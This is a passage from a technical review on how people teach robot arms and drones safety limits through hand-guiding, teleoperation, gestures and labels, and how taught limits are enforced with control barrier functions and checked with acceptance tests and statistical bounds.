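The volunteering group gave fewer answers, but these averages suggest that it gave about 1.2 thumbs-down per person, compared with 0.6 in the other group. Volunteered answers also agreed better with people's answers to a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt. The estimated difference in this relationship was 1.0, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 1.9. The extra requests did not noticeably increase people's mental workload.

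This is reasonable evidence that volunteered feedback captures more of people's safety concerns, but not that it detects more physical danger. Coroiu and colleagues measured danger by how soon the robot would have hit someone at its current speed, taking the shortest time in the five seconds before each answer. The groups differed only slightly on this measure, and the 95 percent interval included zero. The direction of the estimate even suggests that danger to the participant affected volunteered answers less.

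The requests also came at a poor time, just after the robot had finished a delivery. People may have been pleased with it then, and a close pass might have happened much earlier. The robot always stopped before a collision, so people could truthfully say it had kept enough distance even if it had made them nervous. Improving the questions and their timing might have reduced the difference.

When a robot relies on people to volunteer feedback, some may give none. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people who gave no feedback, so the averages don't include them. All four were probably in the volunteering group, and if so, about one in seven of that group taught the robot nothing. A home robot could combine the two approaches by letting people report a problem at any time and asking about specific moments when it was unsure. As with corrections, it should not treat silence as approval.

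### When labels are wrong

Gong and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some at random in four simulated tasks. With correct labels, violations stayed within the permitted amount in all four. They exceeded it in one task when 20 percent of the safety labels were wrong, and in two when 30 percent were wrong.

Asking several people helps if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each person labels 10 percent of clips wrongly. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two people are wrong or all three are:

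3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

Calling a dangerous motion safe is usually worse than calling a safe one dangerous, but a majority vote gives both mistakes equal weight. If the robot instead treats a clip as unsafe whenever at least one of the three people labels it unsafe, it will miss 0.1 percent of dangerous clips but reject 27 percent of safe ones. This rule therefore makes most sense where a single violation could injure someone.

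Neither rule helps if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the collision in 10 percent of dangerous clips. All three people see the same picture and answer "safe", so both rules label these clips safe, and asking a hundred people would not help. The labelers' agreement would also make the labels look more reliable than they are.

*SafeStage* (2026) compared people's labels on 240 videos of simulated robots with the results of automatic safety checks. The reported scores imply that the two disagreed on nine videos, and that in seven of these the automatic check found a violation but people did not. The checks may have been wrong in some of those cases, but the paper warns that brief contacts and gaps that are slightly too small can be hard to see on video.

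Kim and colleagues found that people's labels often disagreed with automatic checks of the simulator's records, partly because some collisions were clear on camera but not in the robot's recorded path. Labelers therefore need several camera angles and, where contact matters, readings from a force sensor. They should also be able to answer "can't tell", so the robot doesn't learn from guesses.

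## Choosing a channel: expressiveness, effort, errors and user preference

The choice of channel should depend first on the kind of limit being taught, because some channels cannot convey some limits. Pushing a robot, steering it remotely, marking places and labelling recordings also take different amounts of effort and lead to different mistakes.

### What each channel can convey

In the table below, "states" means that the person gives the robot the boundary itself, and "implies" means that the person gives examples or corrections from which the robot has to infer it. The gesture column covers marking a place by pointing, with a laser pointer or cones, or on a map. The entries follow from how the channels work, not from a study that tested every combination.

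| Limit | Physical guidance | Teleoperation | Gesture marking a place | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed no-go area | Implies | Implies | States | Implies |
| No-go area around a movable object | Implies | Implies | States, if the robot tracks the object | Implies |
| Tilt of the gripper | Implies | Implies | Cannot convey | Implies |
| Posture of the whole arm | Implies | Depends on the device | Cannot convey | Implies |
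| Speed | Implies, poorly | Implies, poorly | Cannot convey | Implies |
| Distance from people | Implies, poorly | Implies | Cannot convey | Implies |
| Contact force | Implies, with a sensor between hand and tool | Implies, with a force sensor | Cannot convey | Implies, if the screen shows force readings |
| Conditional rule | Implies | Implies | Cannot convey | Implies |

A user can specify a limit directly by marking a place, but only if the limit is spatial. A raised palm that means "stop" is much like an "unsafe" label. It signals that something is wrong at that moment but doesn't identify the problem, which could be speed, tilt or anything else.

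People could also specify some limits by hand-guiding the robot if it had a mode for this. Someone could tilt the gripper to the steepest angle they would accept and press a button to save that angle as the limit. In an ordinary demonstration, the robot records only the angles the person happened to use, and the real limit may be well beyond them.

Whether a person can teach posture by teleoperation depends on the device. With a 3D mouse, the person controls only the gripper and software chooses the joint angles, so the position of the elbow contains no information about what the person wants. With hand-guiding or a leader arm, the person can set every joint.

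Speed is hard to convey by hand because a robot arm is heavy. Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* that gravity compensation holds the arm up but leaves the person to overcome its inertia, which makes fast motions difficult to demonstrate. If someone guides a mug at 0.2 meters per second, the robot cannot tell whether they consider anything faster unsafe or could not move the arm faster. With a 3D mouse, the sensitivity setting also affects the speed. People can judge speed more easily by labelling recordings, and if they already know the number they want, they should type it into a settings menu.

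Hand-guiding is also a poor way to teach a robot to keep its distance from people. The teacher has to stand within reach of the arm, so every demonstration shows the robot close to a person. The robot would learn that such closeness is acceptable unless it ignored the teacher, in which case it would need another person in the scene to learn from.

To learn a conditional rule, the robot needs examples both with and without the condition, such as a full cup and an empty one. Labels are convenient for this because software can fill or empty the cup in a simulated scene. A border on a floor plan can't express such a rule because it applies whether the cup is full or empty.

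### Hand-guiding, joystick and hand gestures

Vanc and colleagues had eight people aged 24 to 40 demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm by guiding it by hand, steering it with a gamepad's joysticks, and steering it with hand gestures. The tasks were to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. Each person used all three methods on seven starting arrangements spread across the tasks, which gave 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 demonstrations. The robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times under the same conditions, without learning from them.

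| | Hand-guiding | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful replays, peg | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Successful replays, probe | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Successful replays, cable | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Average duration, peg | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Average duration, probe | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Average duration, cable | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.71 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
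| Frustration (1–7) | 2.14 | 3.57 | 3.00 |

The joystick worked best for the peg task, where people could pick up the peg from above without turning the gripper much. Hand-guiding did best on the other two tasks, but its lead in success rate was small. Each channel had only 16 cable demonstrations, so the gap between 58.1 and 48.8 percent is about one and a half demonstrations.

The differences in time are larger. Dividing the average duration by the success rate gives a rough estimate of how long someone would need to produce one usable demonstration. For the cable task, the results are:

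- hand-guiding: 24.0 / 0.581 = 41 seconds
- joystick: 65.3 / 0.531 = 123 seconds
- hand gestures: 74.8 / 0.488 = 153 seconds

This assumes that failed demonstrations take as long as successful ones and leaves out the time needed to discover a failure. For the peg task, the same calculation gives 20, 26 and 41 seconds, so hand-guiding saves much less time when the motion is simple.

All eight participants found hand-guiding the easiest method, and five preferred it for future use. Two preferred gestures, even though the system sometimes lost track of their hands or moved the arm up or down when they did not intend it to. The joystick was the least physically demanding method, at 1.57 out of 7, but people had to think about which button to press and had to move and turn the gripper separately.

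These separate movements could mislead a robot that infers limits from detours. Suppose someone steers a mug 40 centimeters across a table and then 30 centimeters forward. The path is 70 centimeters long, while the direct route is 50. Under Chou and colleagues' 90 percent rule for imperfect teachers, any path shorter than 63 centimeters would count as certainly unsafe. The robot would therefore infer that something forbidden lies on the direct route, even though the person took the longer path only because they were moving the joystick in one direction at a time.

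Hand-guiding causes a different kind of error. People tend to watch the gripper and may leave the rest of the arm in a position that suits the current movement but makes the next one awkward.

Vanc and colleagues considered about 4 percent of the demonstrations (roughly seven) unsafe to replay because the robot could have damaged itself or the task board. They do not say which channels these came from. Participants gave these unsafe demonstrations even though they had received safety advice and were trying to do the task properly, so some seem likely in homes too. If each demonstration has a 4 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one in a set of ten is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about a third. This matters for methods such as Scobee and Sastry's, which treat everything a person demonstrates as permitted.

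### Mental and physical effort

Other studies also found hand-guiding faster than remote control, but more physically tiring. Smith and Kennedy (2024), in *Towards Accessible Robot Control*, had 25 people do household-style tasks by hand-guiding the arm, using a 3D mouse, and dragging a virtual gripper seen through a mixed-reality headset. With the two remote methods, people were about 1.5 to 2 times slower and up to four times less successful. They often got stuck when the arm was near its joint limits. When guiding the arm by hand, they could feel which way it could move.

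Everyone in the study used hand-guiding first, while they were still learning the tasks. This probably made hand-guiding look worse than it is, although tiredness may have affected the results for the later methods. Participants rated hand-guiding the most physically demanding method and the 3D mouse the least. Mental demand did not differ significantly between the methods, unlike in Vanc and colleagues' study.

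*DexDirect* (2026) reports an overall workload score of 2.01 for guiding a robot arm by hand, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for two remote-control systems. Mental effort fell the most, since people no longer had to work out how their movements corresponded to the robot's. The paper describes this as exchanging mental effort for physical effort.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many demonstrations the robot needs. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared hand-guiding with two forms of remote control, a virtual-reality controller and a 3D mouse. The 12 participants were computer science and engineering students aged 19 to 29, half of whom considered themselves experts at training robots. They needed less practice with hand-guiding before they felt confident, and found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but more physically demanding. Most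 preferred it for getting a robot to do a particular task, but most chose remote control for collecting a large amount of data.

This is partly because the robot has to replay hand-guided recordings. Even so, hand-guiding may take less time overall. If each 24-second cable demonstration in Vanc and colleagues' study had needed a replay of the same length, the time per usable demonstration would have risen from 41 to 83 seconds, still less than the 123 seconds needed with the joystick. Physical effort therefore seems to matter at least as much as time.

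A household teaching a safety constraint may never reach that point. Xie and colleagues' participants needed about seven pushes to teach a robot arm to pour safely, whereas Li and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each combination of task and channel. When a person will give only a few signals, the channel people prefer for teaching a single task is probably the better guide.

### Why hand-guided recordings lose force

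Li and colleagues also trained robots on the demonstrations, but all the training data came from one person who had practiced each channel equally. The results therefore show how the channels compared for that person, not how well the 12 participants taught. Robots trained on hand-guided demonstrations did better than the others at opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, but worse at pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitizer.

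The pump was difficult because the hand-guided recordings contained the arm's position but not the force of the press. The robot used impedance control, so it pressed only when its target lay beyond the arm's actual position. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per meter, for example, the target has to be 4 centimeters past the surface for the arm to press with 20 newtons. In a hand-guided recording, the arm's position is on the surface, so a robot that uses it as the target will hardly press. During teleoperation, the person keeps pushing the target down until the pump moves, and the robot records that target.

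Li and colleagues dealt with this by replaying the motion a second time and adding the error from the first attempt to the commands. The pump then worked, but the motion became jerky, and the robots learned poorly from it. A force sensor would have been better.

Even with a sensor, hand-guiding may misrepresent how much force is acceptable. In *Towards an intuitive industrial teaching interface for collaborative robots*, Dall'Alba and Boriero (2025) compared a gamepad with hand-guiding on assembly tasks. The gamepad took longer but gave shorter paths and lower contact forces. A robot that treated the greatest force in its demonstrations as the limit would therefore learn a higher limit from hand-guiding. Remote control may be worth the extra time when teaching a constraint on force.

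Li and colleagues suggest combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from the virtual-reality controller. On the drawer and glass tasks, this improved success by an average of 20 percent over using one channel. On the glass task, however, 100 mixed demonstrations led to 75 percent success and 100 hand-guided ones to 70 percent, a difference of one trial in 20. The benefit of mixing is mostly that it takes less physical effort than guiding the robot by hand for every demonstration.

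### When a hand-held tool works better

Maric, Zoric and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about hand-guiding in *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024). They had 24 people aged 22 to 28 connect dots on a whiteboard with straight lines, either by guiding a robot arm that held a marker or by drawing with a hand-held marker that cameras tracked. Drawing with the hand-held marker was about eight times faster and imposed about half the workload. People also drew straighter lines with it and pressed more lightly and steadily. When they guided the robot, the marker often lost contact with the board.

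The results are consistent because the studies compared hand-guiding with different alternatives. Vanc and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared it with remote control, while Maric and colleagues compared it with using a pen, which people have practiced for years. People find it easier to move a robot arm by hand than by remote control, and easier still to use a pen without involving the robot.

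*Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations* (Praveena, Subramani and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of demonstrating a task. Twenty-four people stacked blocks with their bare hands, with tongs fitted with sensors, by guiding a robot arm by hand, and by steering it remotely with a virtual-reality controller. Hands and tongs were faster, smoother and more accurate than either way of moving the robot, and participants found them easier and more enjoyable. They found hand-guiding physically strenuous and remote control mentally demanding. They were about equally confident that a robot could learn from their demonstrations, whichever method they used.

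The drawback is that a robot may be unable to copy what a person does. Some people turned a block over between their fingers, which a two-finger gripper can't do. The tongs discouraged this because they have much the same limitations as a gripper. Maric and colleagues measured only the lines people drew, not whether a robot could reproduce them. A tracked tool also doesn't show where the robot's elbow should go, so it is unsuitable for teaching limits on posture.

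The tracked marker in Maric and colleagues' study could be very useful for marking no-go areas because it can locate points to within a millimeter. Someone could use it to trace the edge of a laptop far more precisely than people marked carpets in the studies of virtual borders. But the system needs several motion-capture cameras, which few homes have.

A virtual robot also spares the user from moving a heavy arm. *EVE* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tablet app that shows a life-size robot arm on the user's own table. The user moves the arm by hand through the camera view, watches a replay and can then change any part of the path. Fourteen people compared the app with hand-guiding, a virtual-reality controller and an older app. An attempt counted as successful only if the person finished the task within three minutes without hitting anything else, which makes success a closer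 measure of safety than task completion alone.

EVE had the highest success rate. People rated its usability 77.8 out of 100, compared with 86.0 for hand-guiding and 27.3 for the virtual-reality controller. The collision comparison is not entirely fair, because a real arm visibly knocks things over, whereas a researcher had to judge by eye whether the virtual arm had passed through an object. People could also try again after a collision if they had time left. Still, a virtual arm has a clear advantage for teaching limits, since a person can show it carrying a full mug over a laptop without risking a spill.

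### Age, strength and experience

Most of these participants were young. The oldest was 40 in Vanc and colleagues' study, 29 in Li and colleagues' and 28 in Maric and colleagues'. None of the three papers reports separate results for disabled people. Yet hand-guiding depends on strength and reach, and remote control depends on fine finger movements and familiarity with controllers.

*Versatile Demonstration Interface* (Hagenow, Kontogiorgos and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that people can use to guide a robot arm, or detach and use by hand while the robot's camera follows it. An older group of nine people, aged 33 to 69 and nearly all with a background in manufacturing, tried both methods and remote control with a 3D mouse. Six ranked the detached tool first, three ranked hand-guiding first, and none ranked remote control first. Several expected remote control to be more popular with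 younger workers who play video games. Smith and Kennedy found that people with more gaming experience tended to do better with the remote methods. Studies of students may therefore underestimate how hard remote control is for other people.

They may also underestimate how tiring hand-guiding is. Dall'Alba and Boriero chose 20 participants with a range of physical characteristics and found that these characteristics made less difference with the gamepad than with hand-guiding. That is a good reason to offer a gamepad to someone who cannot comfortably move the robot arm, but a person with arthritis might find small buttons as difficult as a heavy arm.

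Hand gestures need neither strength nor buttons. In *A Comparative Study of MR-Based Hand Gesture Control and Teach Pendant Programming*, Manoli, Mattera and colleagues report that people found mixed-reality gestures easier and less physically demanding than hand-guiding or a teach pendant, the handheld control panel of an industrial robot. Performance was also consistent across groups of users. Gestures did better here than in the study by Vanc and colleagues, so the quality of the system may matter as much as the channel.

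Motors could also make hand-guiding lighter. Tuma and colleagues use sensors in the arm's joints to estimate how the person is pushing, and the motors then help in that direction. In a study with 16 people, this significantly reduced physical effort, the main complaint about this channel, and participants clearly preferred it to ordinary hand-guiding. The robot maker KUKA funded the work and hosted the study, so an independent test would be valuable.

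### How far the results apply to safety constraints

None of these studies asked people to teach a safety constraint. They mostly measured whether people or robots completed a task, which can be a poor guide to whether a robot would learn a constraint. For example, a demonstration that moves a mug carefully around a laptop but stops short of the table's edge counts as a failure, although it is much more useful for teaching the robot to avoid the laptop than a successful delivery that passes straight over it.

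The findings about effort probably carry over best from teaching tasks to teaching limits. The arm is just as heavy in both cases, and a 3D mouse is just as confusing after the gripper has turned around. But hand-guiding should be less tiring when people briefly push a moving robot than when they demonstrate whole motions.

The success rates carry over less well from learning tasks to learning limits, because a channel that produces smooth, successful motions may still not show why a path bends. More varied demonstrations could help with learning limits. Li and colleagues found that remote control covered a wider range of positions than hand-guiding. That variety can make the data inconsistent for learning a task, but it also lets the robot infer that each additional position the arm visits safely is allowed.

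The findings on user preference are the least certain. In Vanc and colleagues' study, five of eight people preferred hand-guiding. With so small a sample, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths. Participants also used each channel only briefly, with nothing of their own at risk. Someone who has to protect a child from boiling water may accept a slower channel if it lets them see exactly what the robot has learned.

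A more informative study would have the same people teach one limit, such as keeping a mug 30 centimeters from a laptop, through each channel. Researchers could then measure how often the robot broke the limit on new routes and how much safe space it avoided. Until such results exist, the choice of channel has to rest partly on how each one works.

### A procedure for choosing

Someone who needs to teach a limit can narrow the choice in four steps.

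1. Check physical access. If the arm is too heavy for the teacher, out of reach, or likely to hurt them if it moves unexpectedly, rule out hand-guiding. Use remote control, marking or labels instead.

2. Find the kind of limit in the table. Mark a fixed area directly, and type in a speed if the number is known. For posture, use hand-guiding or a leader arm. For force, use a channel with a suitable sensor. If the limit depends on an object or a condition, make sure the robot can detect it.

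3. Estimate how many signals the robot will need, and multiply by the time each one takes. At the rates for the cable task, 100 usable demonstrations would take about 70 minutes by hand-guiding and 3.4 hours by joystick, not counting replays. Labelling 2,000 pairs of clips at 10 seconds each would take 5.6 hours. For a few signals, choose the channel that the teacher finds easiest to understand. For many, avoid the one that tires them most.

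4. Consider what a wrong limit would cost. If the worst outcome is a dirty rug, one channel is enough. If it is a burn, teach the limit through two channels that tend to fail in different ways, and keep the stricter result. Late pushes can make a limit too loose, for example, while labels can miss contact that the camera does not show. If the pushes suggest a distance of 26 centimeters and the labels suggest 35, the robot should stay 35 centimeters away.

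For the top of a staircase, this means marking a border with a wide margin. For a laptop that people move around, the owner could push an empty mug aside a few times from different directions, then label some replays near the learned boundary. This requires a light arm and a robot that can recognize the laptop.

When a robot handles boiling water near a child, the owner should not start with pushes or demonstrations, because they would put someone within reach of the arm and don't convey distance from other people well. A manufacturer could set a cautious minimum distance using labels from simulated scenes, and let the owner increase it but not reduce it.

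## Enforcing a taught limit and testing it

A robot that has been taught a limit, such as keeping hot drinks away from a laptop, also needs a way to enforce it. A control program trained only on demonstrations that respect the limit can still break it often.

### Why a learned limit needs its own enforcement

Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated two-armed robot in *ActSafeGuard*. They set each joint's limits at the smallest and largest angles it reached in the demonstrations, so every demonstration stayed within them. They trained two control programs on the demonstrations and ran them in similar scenes. One program kept to the limits in 51 percent of time steps and the other in 23 percent. The limits were as tight as the data allowed, so some violations were probably tiny. But a program that copies safe motion approximately will sometimes slightly exceed the limits, and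 nothing in its training prevents that.

Both programs produce a movement by refining a random guess in small steps. Ma and colleagues' method shortens any refinement step that would cross a limit. With this method, the robot kept to its limits at every time step. Its task success rate rose from 75 to 80 percent with one program and fell from 83 to 82 percent with the other.

Designers can also avoid retraining by putting a safety filter between a finished program and the motors. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that maps the free space around an arm and checks points all over the arm and whatever it is holding. In 1,600 simulated runs among obstacles, it raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 percent. When the filter ignored the held object, the share was only 76.7 percent, so a filter meant to protect a laptop from a mug needs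 the mug's shape as well as the arm's. Some of the remaining collisions involved obstacles that the cameras did not capture or objects that slipped in the gripper.

### The simplest barrier

Many filters use a control barrier function, which limits how fast a robot may approach a boundary. Suppose a mug must stay at least 10 centimeters from a laptop, and let *h* be the distance it has left:

*h* = distance to the laptop − 10 centimeters.

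The mug is within the limit as long as *h* is zero or more. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general condition, which in its simplest form is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive number called the gain. If the laptop is not moving, *h* shrinks at the speed *v* at which the mug approaches it, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. Substituting this gives

*v* ≤ *γh*.

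The approach speed may not exceed the gain times the remaining distance. With a gain of 2 per second, the robot may approach at 0.6 meters per second when it has 30 centimeters left and at 0.1 meters per second when it has 5 centimeters left. At the limit, the permitted approach speed is zero.

Even a robot that always approaches as fast as the rule permits will not cross the limit. Its remaining distance follows

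*h*(*t*) = *h*(0) × e^(−*γt*),

which gets ever smaller but never reaches zero. Starting with 30 centimeters left, the mug has 4 centimeters left after one second and about half a centimeter after two.

Some older methods required that *h* never decrease. Ames and colleagues explain that this is stricter than necessary. A mug with 30 centimeters left could never come any closer, even though it would be safe at 20.

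The rule also works if the mug is already past the limit, for instance because someone slid the laptop toward it. If the mug is 5 centimeters too close, *h* is −5 centimeters, and the rule requires the mug to move away from the laptop at at least 0.1 meters per second.

The filter changes the robot's command as little as possible. Suppose the mug has 10 centimeters left and the control program commands 0.5 meters per second toward the laptop and 0.3 sideways. The rule limits the approach speed to 0.2, so the filter reduces 0.5 to 0.2 and leaves the sideways motion alone. The mug moves past the laptop instead of stopping in front of it.

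A limit on the arm's distance from a child must account for the child's speed. If a child runs toward the arm at 1 meter per second with 30 centimeters left, the rule permits the gap to close at only 0.6 meters per second, so the arm has to back away at 0.4 meters per second. A fast enough obstacle could require the arm to move faster than its motors allow, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, and no choice of gain can solve that problem.

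### Choosing the gain

A high gain lets the robot work quickly and brake late, while a low gain slows it down well before the limit. Every positive gain is safe in theory, but the filter assumes that the arm moves at exactly the commanded speed, and real motors take time to change speed. In *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems*, Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames (2020) simulated a six-jointed arm moving near an obstacle. The arm avoided the obstacle with gains between 0.5 and 1, but not with gains between 2 and 3.

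As a rough model, suppose the arm's speed approaches the commanded speed gradually, with a time constant *τ*. The highest gain that avoids crossing the limit is then 1/(4*τ*), or 1.25 per second for a time constant of 0.2 seconds. With that time constant, an arm that uses a gain of 2 per second and starts at 0.6 meters per second, 30 centimeters from the limit, would overshoot it by a little under a centimeter. The manufacturer should therefore measure how quickly the arm responds before choosing a gain.

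A filter also checks the command only at intervals. *Can I join you?* (2026), a study of humanoid group repositioning among obstacles, uses this kind of filter and describes it as a safety intervention rather than a guarantee against collisions. A filter that checks dozens of times a second adds little error near a stationary laptop, but the delay between checks matters more near someone moving quickly.

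### Adding a margin for teaching errors

The barrier enforces whatever distance the robot learned, even if the person taught it badly. Designers already add margins for the size of the robot and the obstacle. A taught limit needs another margin, because late pushes, tracking errors and badly aimed pointers can put the learned boundary too close to the obstacle. If taught distances in tests are too short by more than 5 centimeters only one time in 20, a 5-centimeter margin would be enough for the other 19.

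Margins use up space. Suppose a laptop measuring 35 by 25 centimeters lies in the middle of a table measuring 150 by 80, with their long sides parallel. If every part of the mug must stay a distance *d* from the laptop, the forbidden area is

35 × 25 + 2 × (35 + 25) × *d* + π*d*².

| Margin added to a taught limit of 10 cm | Share of the table that is forbidden | Gap between forbidden area and table's long edge |
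|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17.5 cm |
| 5 cm | 28% | 12.5 cm |
| 10 cm | 38% | 7.5 cm |

The gap may matter more than the area. A mug 8 centimeters wide can get past the laptop with a 5-centimeter margin, but not with a 10-centimeter one unless it hangs over the edge of the table. A slightly larger margin can therefore make the robot refuse a task that would otherwise need only a small detour.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* gives a way to calculate how cautious a boundary should be when people teach it by stopping the robot. If the robot becomes unsafe in a share *β* of runs, and its owner accepts unsafe runs without warning in a share *η* of all runs, the warning system can miss at most *η*/*β* of the unsafe runs. In one of the paper's simulations, a quadcopter crashed in 52 percent of runs. To keep crashes without warning below 5 percent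 of all runs, the system could miss at most 0.05/0.52, or 9.6 percent, of the crashes. Lowering this share enlarges the suspect region and causes more false alarms.

### Teaching when and how strongly to intervene

Two people may agree on where a limit lies but want different warnings as they approach it. Someone flying a drone by remote control may want an early, firm warning near pedestrians and hardly any near a wall. The gains that control these warnings are difficult to set by hand because their effects are hard to predict. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) instead lets operators demonstrate the warnings they want.

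The operator steers with a pen-like device that can push back against their hand. Because the operator's commands change the drone's acceleration, the barrier has two gains:

d²*h*/d*t*² ≥ −*k*₁*h* − *k*₂ d*h*/d*t*.

The gain *k*₁ applies to the remaining distance and *k*₂ to the speed of approach. If both are 4, a drone that is 30 centimeters from the limit and approaching it at 0.5 meters per second must brake at 0.8 meters per second squared. Lowering *k*₁ to 3 raises the required braking to 1.1 meters per second squared. The device pushes with a force proportional to the difference between the safe command and the operator's own, so the lower *k*₁ produces a firmer push.

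Teaching takes four steps:

1. The operator flies the drone with standard gains while the system records the flight and the forces.
2. They replay the flight, watching the drone's camera view and feeling the forces again. At moments of their choice, they make the force stronger or weaker, but they cannot change its direction.
3. The software fills in the moments between these edits with a smooth curve that returns to the original force where nobody has changed anything.
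4. It adjusts the gains until the barrier produces forces as close as possible to the edited ones.

Zhang and Tron tested this on 358 moments from one simulated flight. The mean squared difference between the forces the operator wanted and the forces the system produced fell by 23.1 percent, from 1.8786 to 1.4451. Most of the reduction came from learning one pair of gains for all obstacles, which lowered the error to 1.5147. The rest came from using separate gains for the two most relevant kinds of object.

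More than three quarters of the error remained, partly because a few gains cannot reproduce every edit. Zhang and Tron measured the error on the same moments they had used to fit the gains, so the figures do not show how well the warnings would suit a new flight. In a demonstration with a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, none near another and a weaker one near a third, and the learned gains produced that pattern. They have not yet run a user study, so there is no evidence about how much effort the editing takes or whether it makes flying safer.

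The force in this system is only a warning to the operator. The drone always carries out the operator's command, so an operator who ignores the push can still fly into the obstacle. If the operator removes the force near a wall, the system has no other protection there.

The same teaching method would need restrictions in a filter that overrides commands. With the simple one-gain rule, making the filter respond later and more gently means raising the gain, and too high a gain lets a real arm cross the limit. Someone who finds the filter annoying could gradually teach it to brake too late, so the manufacturer should cap the gain and let people adjust it only below the cap.

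### Designing an acceptance test

Before relying on a taught limit, someone should try to make the robot break it. Ordinary use is a poor test because the robot may never go near the laptop. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a better test, in which researchers commanded a mobile robot to drive straight ahead at 0.75 meters per second, whatever was in front of it, and observed whether the safety filter intervened. The robot waited for a person crossing its path and steered around a stationary obstacle. To test the laptop limit, the tester can command the arm to carry a mug of cold water straight toward a worthless object of the same shape.

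The test should include:

- approaches from every side and from above, since the drone that learned only the top edge of its gate passed a test that never challenged the bottom one
- different tasks, such as delivering a mug, clearing it away and pouring from it
- different objects, such as a full mug, an empty mug, a tall glass and a second laptop
- situations nobody taught, such as a closed laptop, a laptop partly hidden by a book, or someone moving it while the arm is on its way

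If testing time is short, it makes sense to vary the layout before the lighting. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that robot control programs are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and to where the robot and objects start than to lighting or background.

The tester should record violations separately from needless refusals, in which the robot stops or gives up even though the task can be done safely. A robot that never moves commits no violations, so counting only violations would make it look perfect. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives a less extreme example, in which a filter prevented a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag. To find needless refusals, the test should include tasks the robot ought to complete, such as carrying a dry sponge over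 the laptop or moving a mug past the laptop just outside the margin.

Wilkinson and colleagues' results show how much a single score can conceal. They compared their filter with one that protects only the gripper.

| Share of simulated runs | No filter | Gripper only | Whole arm and held object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, all tasks | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Task completed, all tasks | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
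| Completed with no collision, all tasks | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
| No collision, tasks with varied target objects | 26.8% | 73.5% | 94.2% |
| Task completed, tasks with varied target objects | 49.5% | 68.2% | 39.0% |

The two filters score about equally on the combined measure in the third row, but the gripper-only filter allowed three times as many collisions, while the whole-arm filter left more tasks unfinished. The whole-arm filter would be the better choice for protecting a child, but might not be worth the extra unfinished tasks if the robot could only break a cheap vase.

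*ROBOGATE* (2026) avoids this problem by setting five separate thresholds for a robot that picks up objects, including a success rate of at least 92 percent and no collisions. The robot has to meet all five, so it cannot make up for a collision by working faster. A household could likewise require no violations and, for example, needless refusals in at most one task in ten.

### How many clean trials are enough

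Suppose a robot breaks its limit in a share *p* of trials. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a violation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5 percent, the chance of 59 clean trials in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. A robot that bad would therefore fail the test more than 95 percent of the time, so someone who sees 59 clean trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 5 percent. In general, *n* clean trials give an upper bound of

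1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the bound for 20 trials, and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives those for 299 and 2,995. The last two columns assume that a trial takes two minutes and that the robot carries five mugs a day.

| Clean trials | Violation rate is below | Testing time | At that rate, one violation every |
|---|---|---|---|
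| 20 | 13.9% | 40 minutes | 1.4 days |
| 59 | 5% | 2 hours | 4 days |
| 299 | 1% | 10 hours | 20 days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 hours | 200 days |

Passing 59 trials is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) similarly warns that safety calculations based on 59 runs do not exclude rare violations. Few households would run 299 trials, so the manufacturer needs to test any limit that protects someone from serious injury, doing much of the testing in simulation.

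If a violation occurs, the tester cannot fix the fault, repeat that one trial and keep the other 58. The repair changes the robot being tested, so the count starts again. A tester who wants to allow for one violation can plan 93 trials from the start, since at most one violation in 93 also supports a bound of 5 percent.

The rate of needless refusals should also be reported with a range. If the robot needlessly refuses 6 of 59 safe tasks, the observed rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 20 percent.

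All these figures require independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of bound to simulated robots, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every run. Repeating a trial with the mug and laptop in the same places adds much less information. If a tester runs each of ten arrangements six times, the robot may behave identically in all six runs of an arrangement. The 60 trials could then give no more information than ten, and ten trials without a violation give a bound of 26 percent.

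### Why taught situations are not enough

The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. If the tester always puts the laptop where it was during teaching, 59 trials without a violation show only that the robot rarely breaks the limit when the laptop is in that position.

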